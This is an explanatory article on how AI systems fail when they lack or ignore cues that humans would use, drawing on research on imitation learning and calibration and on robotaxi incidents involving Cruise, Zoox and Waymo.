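# Missing sensory channels as a hidden source of AI failure in deployment

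## What does it mean for an AI system to lack a sensory channel?

An AI system lacks a sensory channel when people doing the same job receive some kind of information that the system has no sensor or input for. People who drive, nurse, answer phones or run machinery use several senses and rely on what other people tell them. A system that takes over part of such a job has only the sensors and data fields that its designers chose beforehand. It can therefore fail in situations that a person would have handled, even when every component works and the software reasons correctly about the data it has.

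When buildings hide an ambulance on a side street, drivers on the main road can still hear its siren, because sound bends around corners and bounces off walls. They can then slow down, work out roughly where the siren is coming from and give way. An automated car can do much the same if it has microphones. Waymo (2026), which runs robotaxis in at least ten cities, mounts several on the outside of its cars and reports that the system can often detect a siren, and its direction of travel, before the ambulance comes into view. The direction determines how the car should respond. Waymo (2017) explained that its cars may pull over for a siren behind them but yield at the intersection for one ahead.

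A car needs more than microphones to respond to a sound. Schulz, Mattar and colleagues (2020), in *Hearing What You Cannot See*, put 56 microphones on the roof of a Toyota Prius and recorded ordinary cars approaching five T-junctions with blind corners in Delft. The direction of the loudest sound was a poor guide to where the hidden car was, because the sound often reflected off the wall on the opposite side. So they trained a classifier on the pattern of sound energy across all angles in front of the Prius. When the Prius was stationary, the classifier was right 92% of the time and reached the accuracy of a camera-based detector more than a second sooner. When the Prius was moving, accuracy was 84% within one type of street. Software had to turn the pattern of echoes into "a vehicle is coming from the left", and a car in traffic would also need a rule for how to respond.

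### Channels, cues and private information

An information channel is a route by which facts about a situation reach a decision-maker, such as hearing, smell, touch or conversation. A cue is a single observable sign that bears on a decision, such as a siren or a patient's grey skin. The same fact can produce cues in more than one channel. For example, a driver can hear an approaching ambulance's siren and see its flashing lights.

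A modality is a type of input that a model can take, such as text, image or sound. A system can lack a channel for a modality that its model supports. For example, a car without a microphone has no sound channel, even if its model accepts sound.

Private information is what a human expert knows about a case that is absent from the system's inputs. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, write the system's inputs as X, the private information as U and the outcome as Y, and assume that

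Y = f(X, U) + ε,

where f is some unknown function and ε is random noise. In their main example, a doctor in an emergency department decides whether to admit a patient with bleeding in the gut. X is the nine values that feed a standard risk score, and U can include whatever the doctor picked up by talking to the patient. The boundary between X and U depends on the system: if the hospital adds a field to the record and the software reads it, a fact moves from U to X.

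Private information can include what a person learned before a decision, not only what they sense while making it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, uses the term "non-algorithmic information" for what advisors learn in meetings about students' interests, struggles and personalities. It contrasts this with algorithmic tools that rely on administrative data alone.

Private information also doesn't guarantee better judgment. Alur and colleagues give a simple example in which Y = X + U + ε. The algorithm has only X but uses it precisely. The expert has both X and U, but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise. For some distributions, the algorithm is clearly more accurate, even though the expert still has information that no algorithm could recover from X.

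Designers often try to fill such a gap with a proxy, a measurement that stands in for a cue the system cannot observe. A proxy can mislead even when it is measured correctly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual on a widely used hazard analysis method, gives the example of a landing aircraft whose wheels lock. The sensor correctly reads a wheel speed of zero while the aircraft is still sliding down the runway. Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, faced a similar problem when they trained software to detect impaired drivers from their speech. They used breath alcohol to measure impairment, and they warn that some people are visibly impaired below the legal limit while others show few signs well above it.

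### Four places where a cue can get lost

The *STPA Handbook* also contains the closest precedent for sorting these failures. It lists reasons a controller (whatever issues the commands) might not receive feedback it needs: no sensor exists, the information never reaches the sensor, the sensor receives the information but sends nothing, or the sensor sends feedback that never arrives. For AI systems, it makes sense to extend the list to the software, which can receive a signal and still not use it.

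| Where the cue gets lost | Example | Type of channel | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor picks it up | A car with cameras, lidar and radar but no microphones drives towards a hidden siren | Missing | A new sensor, a person who supplies the cue, or more cautious behaviour |
| A sensor picks it up, but the signal does not reach the deciding software | A phone agent transcribes a call, and the model that chooses the action reads only the words | Unused | A different pipeline |
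| The software receives the signal but does not recognise the cue | A model gets video of a traffic officer and misreads the gesture | Unused | Better training data or a better model |
| The software recognises the cue but does not act on it | A voice agent identifies a medical monitor beeping behind a caller and schedules the disconnection of service anyway | Unused | A rule, or training, that ties the cue to an action |

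Only a system with no sensor or input for the cue has a missing channel in the strict sense. In the other three rows, the system has an unused channel: the sensor is there, but its signal does not reach the decision or does not affect it. All four failures can look identical from the outside, because the system carries on as if nothing had happened. The distinction matters mostly because of the last column, since a company that buys sensors after every such failure will waste money on some of them.

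Transcription can discard cues that were present in the audio. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, note that a system which converts speech to text before deciding cannot act on the voice, however good its language model is. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, found that one such transcript omitted 35 of 36 second voices in the background and 11 of 13 environmental sounds. The effect of these omissions varies with the task. On the *GlobeAudio* (2026) benchmark, one model's accuracy fell by an average of 8.69 percentage points when it received a transcript instead of the recording. That loss is modest, but an average is a poor guide to the rare call in which the right decision depends on the background sound.

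Failure to recognise a cue is the most familiar of the four. Greer and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text together, could classify the gestures of people directing traffic from camera recordings that clearly showed their arm movements. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 for an expert baseline.

More strangely, a system can recognise a cue and still fail to act on it. Mangla tested 28 voice systems on scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same and only the sound changes. In one scenario, a customer agrees to a disconnection while a medical monitor beeps in the background, and utility rules then require the agent to put a hold on the account. The four leading systems all identified the beeping when Mangla asked what was audible, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the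 hold. Bartelds and colleagues found the same split with emotion. Three of their four systems could reliably tell that a caller was crying, but all four ended the call. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the leading systems' average score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decision-making would raise it by 0.28. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis of synthetic calls, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution, but the gap between them is wide.

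These categories are harder to separate inside a neural network. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) traces tone of voice through several audio-language models and finds that all of them encode it strongly in the early layers that process sound. In some models, however, the eventual predictions about tone depend mostly on the words, while in others they reflect how the speech sounded. The first group could be described as failing to pass the cue on or as failing to recognise it, depending on which part of the network is counted as making the decision. Either way, a new sensor would not help, because these models already receive the cue and don't use it.

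A cue can also get through every stage but arrive too late. Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) describes a robotaxi that identified a siren and braked but still collided with the emergency vehicle.

### What kinds of cue are at stake

Sound is the most studied missing channel. Drivers listen for sirens, horns, shouts and whistles, but Greer and colleagues note that these sounds are largely missing from automated driving datasets and perception software. *The Hearing Car*, Fraunhofer IDMT's description of a German research project, also mentions less deliberate sounds, such as children playing near the road and the hiss of a wet surface. A car might pick up either of these before its cameras and radar detect anything.

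Smell gives early warning of things that are still out of sight. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?* gives the example of smoke and notes more generally that human senses back one another up. A driver can tell by touch and vibration that the car has run over something, and a machinist can tell that a bearing is failing. Many vehicles already carry inertial sensors that register a jolt, so the channel for detecting a bump under the wheels may well be unused rather than missing.

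Other cues are at the edges of the scene. In the Delft recordings, once the test car had rolled forward into the junction, an approaching car could be outside the front camera's frame, though a person would have seen it by turning their head.

Background knowledge of a place is harder to classify. A local driver knows when the school lets out and which underpass floods. The driver learned this earlier by looking, listening and talking to people, so no sensor on the vehicle could supply all of it at the moment of decision. A map or database can hold some of it.

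Social signals, such as a gesture, a look or a tone of voice, often work in combination. Greer and colleagues point out that drivers usually know an officer's gesture is meant for them because the officer faces their car and blows a whistle or shouts a command. A system with only a camera detects the arm movement but may not be able to tell whom the officer is addressing. Police hand signals figured in Waymo's November 2026 recall of 4,488 vehicles, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

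### Broken sensors and bad reasoning

A missing channel is different from a broken sensor. MITRE cites a preliminary analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which found that a faulty sensor falsely indicated a stall and an automated system then pointed the nose down. The standard defence against a false reading is to install duplicate sensors and raise an alarm when they disagree. Duplicates don't help when the channel is missing, because ten cameras can't record the sound of a siren any better than one can. The missing sound also causes no disagreement between the cameras that could trigger an alarm, which is part of why tests tend to miss the gap.

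Bad reasoning over good data is a different problem from a missing channel. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. During the descent the legs deployed as planned, and the footpad sensors detected the resulting vibration, which was within their design limits. They sent a momentary signal to the computer, as required. The computer took the signal to mean that the lander had touched down and shut off the engines, and the craft fell to the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour. Nothing was broken, and a rule to ignore footpad signals while the legs were unfolding would have prevented this particular error without any new hardware.

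Safety engineers use the term functional insufficiency for a hazard that arises because a system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. The term covers both missing channels and poor reasoning, so knowing that a failure is a functional insufficiency is not enough to choose a remedy. The US road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) applied the term to driverless cars that failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones at emergency scenes. All of these are visible, so a missing sensor is not the obvious explanation.

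### Channels that people lack

A self-driving car with lidar, radar and cameras also receives a great deal of information that a human driver never gets. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, in darkness as well as daylight. Radar tracks the distance and speed of objects through rain and snow. Waymo's cameras cover every direction at once, which no driver's eyes can do, and the company says they can pick out detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into them.

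A system can sometimes make up for a missing channel by using another sensor or behaving more cautiously, which is called compensation. For example, a car without microphones can creep out of a narrow street at walking pace. How well another sensor compensates depends on whether it can provide the same information in time. Lidar and radar compensate for a camera's limits in fog or glare, but all three normally need a clear line of sight, so a building that hides an ambulance from the camera will usually hide it from the lidar and radar too.

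## Why do tests not reveal the gap before deployment?

Tests usually fail to reveal a missing channel because the test data come from the same sensors the system uses. A car without microphones produces recordings without sound, so two crossings that differ only in whether a siren was audible become identical entries in the test set. Evaluators cannot tell from those entries why the same action was right at one crossing and wrong at the other.

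The model Y = f(X, U) + ε, with inputs X and private information U, makes this precise. The best a system can do with X alone, measured by squared error, is to predict the average of Y among cases with the same X. If ε is independent of X and U, the expected squared error that remains is

E[Var(Y | X)] = E[Var(f(X, U) | X)] + Var(ε).

The term containing f is the error added by the missing channel, measured as how much the outcome varies with U among cases that look the same to the system. Var(ε) is the variation due to chance. A test set with only X and Y gives the sum of the two terms but not their separate values, although a statistical test by Alur and colleagues can detect U when the data also include experts' decisions. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) derives a more general version of the equation for any omitted variable, and mentions missing radar or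 lidar in automated driving as an example.

Machine-learning researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for error that looks like chance and "epistemic uncertainty" for error that comes from too little data or a poor model. According to *JUCAL* (2026), more training examples reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, whereas measuring more features of each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average. If a company drove its cars another hundred million kilometres without microphones, sirens would therefore still cause errors at the same rate.

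"Irreducible" error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two classes of points that overlap when plotted by one feature and separate completely when plotted by two. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that researchers can't know how predictable an outcome is until they have eliminated every error due to poor measurement and poor models. The small, persistent error rate a test engineer sees could therefore come from chance or from a missing sensor.

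Sometimes a test records no error at all, because the people who label the recordings afterwards have the same silent video as the system. An annotator who watches a car cross on green in front of a hidden ambulance may well mark "proceed" as the correct action, and the system's mistake is then scored as correct.

### A siren at a green light

An invented example shows how little trace the gap can leave in test results. Suppose a robotaxi without microphones crosses junctions on green. Suppose that in 1 of 10,000 crossings it should stop because a hidden ambulance is approaching with its siren on, but the cameras, lidar and radar record nothing unusual until it is too late.

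A system that always proceeds is right 99.99% of the time. It reports 99.99% confidence, so it is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Yet it fails every siren case. If Y is 1 when the car should stop and 0 otherwise, Var(Y | X) is 0.0001 × 0.9999, or roughly 0.0001. The siren accounts for all of that variance, because in this example a driver who can hear it could be right every time.

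Many systems slow down or ask for help when their confidence falls below a threshold. No threshold can pick out the dangerous crossings here, because the confidence is 99.99% at every crossing. The car would drive through all the siren cases with a threshold of 99.9% and stop at every green light with one of 99.995%.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) examines when such thresholds help. Raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining decisions if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. Thresholds worked well when the uncertainty came from sparse data, such as a new user with few ratings, but less well when it came from missing context. On film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings violated this condition three times, as often as discarding decisions at random did. Scores that used recency,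 or disagreement between several models, violated it once or twice. Changing taste in films is very different from a missing microphone, but the siren case should be harder, if anything, because the recency scores at least had some information about what had changed.

Checking calibration more closely doesn't necessarily help either. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. Of these patients, 60% do have cancer, but the group could consist of two equal subgroups, one in which everyone has it and one in which only 20% do. The paper's method for estimating how much of this variation a classifier hides divides cases into regions according to their inputs, so it can find only subgroups that differ in X. The siren crossings don't differ in X, so the method would find nothing wrong.

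*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect predictor's errors can be grouped together. The siren crossings are such a subgroup, in which the system's confidence is 99.99% and its accuracy is zero.

At a million crossings a day, the system fails 100 times a day, but a test of 1,000 crossings has about a 90% chance of containing no siren case. A test needs about 30,000 crossings to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Testers would find it hard to overlook a near miss with an ambulance on a live road test, but in a batch of recordings it would be one error among 30,000 crossings, with inputs that look like all the others.

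### Learning from drivers who can hear

In imitation learning, developers record what experts do and train a model, the imitator, to choose the same actions from the recorded inputs. This might seem to avoid the problem, because human drivers stop for sirens and the recordings include those stops even though they don't include the sound.

However, the recordings don't show why drivers stopped. Suppose drivers also stop in another 1 in 10,000 crossings for other reasons that the sensors miss, such as a shout from the pavement or a smell of burning. All the crossings look alike in the recordings, and drivers stopped in 0.02% of them, so the imitator learns to stop at random in about 0.02% of crossings. At a million crossings a day, it makes about 200 stops, as many as human drivers would, so a comparison of stopping rates would show a close match. But only about one stop every 50 days would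 coincide with a siren. If developers set the imitator to always take the most likely action, it would never stop.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which the student learns the teacher's behaviour averaged over the information that only the teacher has. In one example, a goal lies at the left or right end of a corridor. The teacher is given the goal's location and moves straight there. The student can observe only a few squares in each direction, so it steps left or right with probability 0.5 each until it is close enough to observe one of the ends.

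Etesami and Geiger (2020) apply the idea to motorway driving in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*. Developers of self-driving cars have used drones to record traffic from above, but the footage doesn't show indicator lights. When a car in the slow lane signals before pulling out, a driver behind it in the fast lane might slow down in response. An imitator without access to the light would speed up and slow down at random, and would crash whenever it sped up as the other car pulled out.

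A less obvious error is also possible. In the footage, the other car only ever pulls out when the driver behind slows down. The missing indicator light explains both movements, but a naive analysis would conclude that the other car is reacting to the driver, and that the imitator can safely accelerate because the other car will then stay in its lane.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) quantifies a similar case with a toy model of driving. An unobserved confounder is a hidden factor that influences both the expert's action and the outcome. Here it is the tail light of the car in front, which drone footage does not show. The right action depends on the tail light together with the recorded speeds and positions, and the recorded data can't predict the light. The expert scores 1, but an imitator that reproduces the recorded behaviour exactly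 scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss. More footage would not help, because it could only make the imitator match the recorded behaviour, which it already does.

Demonstrations also leave out exploration. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) notes that an imitator with less information than the expert may have to explore before it acts, and that experts never demonstrate this because they don't need to. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give an example on a grid. The teacher sees every neighbouring square, so it never has to turn round, but the student sees only three squares in front of it and has to turn to see the others. For drivers, the equivalent is edging into a blind junction to look. A driver who can hear that no siren is near has less reason to do this, so a car that has to look because it has no microphones will find few examples to copy.

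### When imitation is still possible

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantees of standard imitation methods assume that the expert and the imitator receive the same observations. According to Mammadov and colleagues, an imitator with different observations can still copy the expert perfectly if, once the imitator's observation is known, nothing else the expert observes changes the expert's action. If the expert acts differently in two situations that look identical to the imitator, no amount of training can reduce the imitation error to zero.

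Zhang and colleagues prove a more permissive condition, because they ask only whether the imitator can match the expert's results, not every action. They start with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and remove the arrows that lead out of the action. The original diagram guarantees that imitation is possible if and only if the imitator has a set of inputs, Z, that makes the action and the outcome independent in the reduced diagram. They call this the π-backdoor criterion.

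In other words, once Z is known, anything else that influenced the expert must not affect the outcome except through the expert's action. If drivers slow down slightly when a favourite song comes on the radio, an imitator can do just as well without hearing the song. A siren is different because the ambulance both makes the driver stop and makes it dangerous to proceed. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives a similar example, in which imitation is impossible because the imitator has no access to the speed limit.

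An imitator can also manage without a channel if its other inputs carry the same information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who responds to car horns and an imitator with no microphone. In its simplified example, the cars ahead, behind and to the side together determine whether a horn sounds. With cameras covering all three directions, the imitator can work out when the driver would have heard a horn and match the driver's score of 1. Without the side camera, it scores 0.5 whatever it does.

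Kumor and colleagues also extend the condition to sequences of actions. An imitator can get one step wrong and still match the expert overall if a later action, based on inputs the imitator does have, makes the mistake irrelevant. A car that doesn't slow down for a siren might still brake in time when the ambulance comes into view.

Past observations can also help. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates cues that the expert sees from noise hidden from both expert and imitator, and uses the history of each run to recover the expert's policy. The history can reveal a hidden factor that has been affecting the run for a while, such as a heavy load in a vehicle, but it cannot reveal an ambulance that has not yet affected anything on the recording.

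The cue may also be missing only from the recordings and be available to the finished system. For example, a car's own cameras can detect indicator lights that do not appear in its training data because the data came from a drone. Etesami and Geiger show that developers can sometimes reconstruct the expert's policy mathematically in this situation, provided they know how the recorded measurements relate to what the expert observed. If the recordings are too coarse, many different policies fit them equally well.

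Every result that relies on a causal diagram requires someone to draw the diagram, and a team that has never thought about sirens won't include them. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to do about a known gap than for discovering one.

Developers who control the expert can also remove its extra information before training starts. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) did this in *LEAD*, using the driving simulator CARLA. The usual expert in CARLA is a program that receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle, including those behind buildings, and the student has to copy it using camera and lidar data. The researchers hid road users from the expert if the student's cameras could not see them, and made the expert drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain. The expert's performance stayed the same. The student's average driving score, which combines route progress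 with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about two kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres.

Mammadov and colleagues automate a similar idea by training the teacher on a representation that keeps only information the student can also get from its own observations. Both methods stop the student from learning to act as if it had the missing cue, but neither supplies the cue. In *LEAD*, this meant having the student copy an expert that left wider margins. Neither method can be applied to recordings of human drivers who had already heard the siren.

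### Proxies that stop working

The siren example assumed that the sensors record nothing unusual. On a real street, other drivers may brake and pedestrians may turn their heads, and a model could learn to stop when the cars around it stop. It would pass an ordinary test, because developers usually test on a held-out part of the same data, where the other drivers can hear too. But if most of the cars at the junction are robotaxis without microphones, none of them brakes first, and the others have nothing to copy.

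In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested a proxy failure of this type in simulation. A four-legged robot walks through a maze towards a goal. The expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator doesn't, but it has a compass whose reading depends on both the robot's direction and a hidden wind. During training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so the imitator might, for instance, learn to turn right whenever the compass points east, even though an eastward gust explains both the reading and the turn. When the wind changes after training, the robot turns into walls.

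Ordinary imitation methods almost never succeeded at the tasks in the study. Two new methods that ignored the misleading inputs reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, even though the robot's direction was still missing. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar in a simulated motorway scene, where the imitator matched the expert only when it ignored a neighbouring car's braking. In both studies, the researchers knew which input was misleading because they had built the simulation. Tagor and colleagues warn that in tasks such as driving, these failures are discovered only after deployment.

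A second model that flags unusual cases can have the same problem. Doku trained classifiers to recognise cases where the main model had made large errors. On the film ratings, they scored about 0.71 on the training data and 0.61 to 0.62 on later or otherwise different data, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The exceptional cases in the training data were a poor guide to later ones.

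### Trials in which a person fills the gap

Developers often test a system while a person is still present, and that person may supply the missing cue without anyone noticing. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can make a model look better than it is. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and the results. The records don't include what the expert was told.

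When the expert opens a box, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is right, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random but treats the choice as if an expert had made it. It again predicts a prize with certainty, but is right only half the time. Ortega and colleagues show how to correct the calculation so that the model's own choices no longer count as evidence. This lowers its confidence to 50%, but the model still doesn't know where the prize is.

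Something similar could happen when driving software runs in the background while a human drives. The driver hears a siren and touches the brake, the car's sensors register the drop in speed, and the software correctly predicts that the car will stop. The software appears to have handled the siren, but nothing would have started the braking without the driver. This is an inference from a two-box example, not a finding from a road trial, but the same logic applies wherever a person's reaction feeds into the system's inputs.

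Safety drivers, who sit in a test vehicle and take over when necessary, can hide the gap more directly. In the invented example, they would prevent all 100 failures a day, and the trial would record no collisions with ambulances. Each day's log would contain 100 takeovers for which the recordings show no reason, and a reviewer could easily attribute them to nervous drivers. The drivers could have explained each takeover if someone had asked them at the time and written down the answer. When the company removes the safety drivers, the 100 daily failures would appear without any change to the software.

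## Which robotaxi failures came from cues a human driver would have used?

Many robotaxis now run without a safety driver, and some of their failures involved cues that a human driver would have used. In the best-documented cases, one of the car's sensors usually picked up the cue but the software didn't use it, so most of these failures were not caused by a missing sensory channel.

### The woman under a Cruise car

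On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

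Cruise (2024) released two investigations, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It traced the second movement to an error in locating the impact on the car. After detecting a collision, the software looked up the positions of the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. By then the woman was so close that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.

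Because the software had classified the collision as a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't treat it as a place to stop, so the car moved forward.

Exponent judged that an alert and attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without finding out more. The driver would not have needed to work out which part of the car had hit the woman. Such a driver would probably have felt the wheel go over something, heard the thud and remembered seeing her a moment earlier, and the car had sensors for most of this.

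The car's ordinary electronics registered the bump. The left front wheel triggered the anti-lock brakes as it ran over the woman, 0.23 seconds after first contact. Traction control activated at 3.8 seconds because her body was resisting the car's movement. The published version of Exponent's analysis blacks out much of its description of the signals the collision software used, so outsiders can't tell whether data on these events never reached that software or reached it and made no difference.

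Two seconds later, a mismatch in wheel speeds made the car stop. But according to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the system had attributed the mismatch to a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that misdiagnosis, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

A camera on the left side also showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, so it lost this cue at the recognition stage. On this point the car had better information than a human driver, who would probably not have seen the legs without leaning out of the window.

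The car also recorded sound. Within seconds of the collision, it sent a three-second clip with audio to Cruise's remote staff, one of whom later said that you could "see and hear the bump". The audio may have gone only to the staff and not to the driving software.

Recognising that the car had hit a person might not have been enough to prevent the dragging. Exponent explains that after a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle like a pedestrian. The software therefore already covered the case where the car had hit someone, but its rule for side impacts still let the car move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that a simple rule would have prevented the dragging: after hitting a pedestrian, the car must wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving.

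Koopman argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the failures began before the impact. The car had been tracking the woman for over half a minute. Almost five seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, and the car kept accelerating. Koopman thinks at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in this type of situation.

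The two analyses differ on whether the car could have avoided her. Koopman cites Exponent's calculations to argue that it could have, if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane. Exponent is more doubtful in its summary, and concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. She landed there 0.78 seconds before the impact, and research Exponent cites suggests drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A human driver's advantage is much clearer after the impact, when the right response was to stay still.

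Koopman also warns readers to assume that both reports present the facts as favourably to Cruise as possible. This makes the admission about the attentive driver more convincing, because it counts against the company that paid for the analysis.

### A fallen rider and a cloud of smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has recalled its software after two incidents in which a human driver would have had an obvious warning. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell right next to it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider.

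In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explains that when its vehicle was stationary or moving at less than half a metre per second, it could lose track of a person lying at certain spots immediately beside it, and then drive off. The recall covered 270 vehicles. Zoox paused its driverless operations and updated the software within two weeks.

A driver would have felt or heard the scooter hit the car, and would have known that the rider was still on the ground even after losing sight of them. Zoox had something similar to a sense of touch, a separate system that detects impacts and notifies remote staff. The company lists this system among its reasons for believing that the problem doesn't arise at higher speeds. Zoox doesn't say whether the system registered the scooter, but if it did, the alert didn't keep the car still.

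In the other incident, on 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke from a fire, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The smoke hid the emergency scene, and nobody had yet put out traffic cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox identified no injuries and no other event of this kind, and by 15 July it had updated the software on all 105 affected vehicles.

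A human driver might have smelled the fire, but the sight of thick smoke across the road was already a good reason to slow down, even if it hid everything behind it. Zoox said its update improved an existing ability to detect smoke, which suggests that the sensors were already picking it up but the software was not recognising it well enough. The smoke also made the fire crew and their vehicles harder to see, so a system that treated it only as poor visibility would not have recognised it as a sign of fire.

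### The cat under the Waymo

The death of a cat in San Francisco is harder to classify, because people who know the technology explain it differently. On the night of 27 October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi stopped outside a shop on 16th Street to pick up passengers, and Kit Kat, the shop's cat, walked underneath it. Meg Brigman, a passer-by, crouched in front of the car and tried to coax him out. When she backed away, the car drove off and a rear tyre hit him.

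Waymo first said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Footage from the shop's security camera contradicts this. Mission Local (2025) reported that the cat had been under the car for about 25 seconds, and that witnesses saw him sitting in front of it for five to eight seconds before that. Waymo's statement also left out Brigman, and the company later said it had not wanted to suggest she was to blame.

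In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), the law professor Matthew Wansley attributes the failure to interpretation. He says that Waymo's cars are good at predicting how passers-by will move, but that this one probably could not tell that a woman crouching and looking underneath it might signal a problem. This fits Waymo's account that the car pulled away once the pedestrian was out of its path, which suggests that the software treated her only as an obstacle.

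Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, blames a lack of "object permanence". She thinks a driver would probably have seen the cat go under the car and understood that it was still there, whereas an automated car immediately loses track of anything that disappears beneath it. Her claim to Mission Local that these vehicles don't have a memory is too sweeping, given how long Cruise's car tracked the woman on the crosswalk. But the weakness she describes is real, since Cruise's car did lose track of the woman at a critical moment and Zoox's could lose track of a person on the ground.

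A third explanation is that the car couldn't detect the cat. A Waymo spokeswoman confirmed that the undercarriage has no sensors and pointed out that human drivers can't see the road beneath their cars either. The shop's owner and Brigman want Waymo to add them.

All three explanations can be true, and each suggests a different remedy: software that interprets a bystander's behaviour, software that remembers what has gone under the car, or a new sensor. A human driver could not have seen under the car and might well have missed a cat at night, but would have been much more likely to notice a woman kneeling in front of the car and peering under it. Wansley's explanation therefore best describes the cue a person would have used.

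A driver could also have talked to Brigman, who said she wondered whether to hit one of the cameras or scream, and then froze. The only official way for someone outside a Waymo to report a problem was to scan a QR code on the car, which opened a web page with contact details. Nobody can do that in the second or two before a car pulls away. Waymo's cars have external microphones, so a scream might have reached a sensor, but it would have helped only if the software had made the car wait in response.

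### Emergency scenes

Similar failures occur in larger numbers at emergency scenes. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers of driverless systems that cars had driven straight into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. It rejected the description of such scenes as rare "edge cases" and summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month to present their solutions. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that the same administration was loosening federal rules to speed up deployment.

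Austin has kept a database of incidents involving automated vehicles since 2023. Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues* (2026), a blog post that quotes at length from the *Austin American-Statesman*, reports that robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of reported incidents between July 2023 and June 2026. After a mass shooting in the city centre on 1 March 2026, as many as five automated vehicles froze near the scene while emergency crews were on their way. One sat across the road for nearly a minute before a police officer could climb into the front seat and move it. Ambulance officials said the delay did not affect any patient's outcome.

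In a private meeting that same month, first responders told federal regulators that Waymo's cars were getting worse. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, published in April 2026, draws on a recording of the meeting. Officials from San Francisco and Austin complained that crews were spending time on stuck cars during emergencies, and one official described "backsliding of some things that had improved upon". Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* also mentions an earlier period of improvement. Waymo says that feedback from first responders has led to improvements and that it has trained more than 35,000 of them in person.

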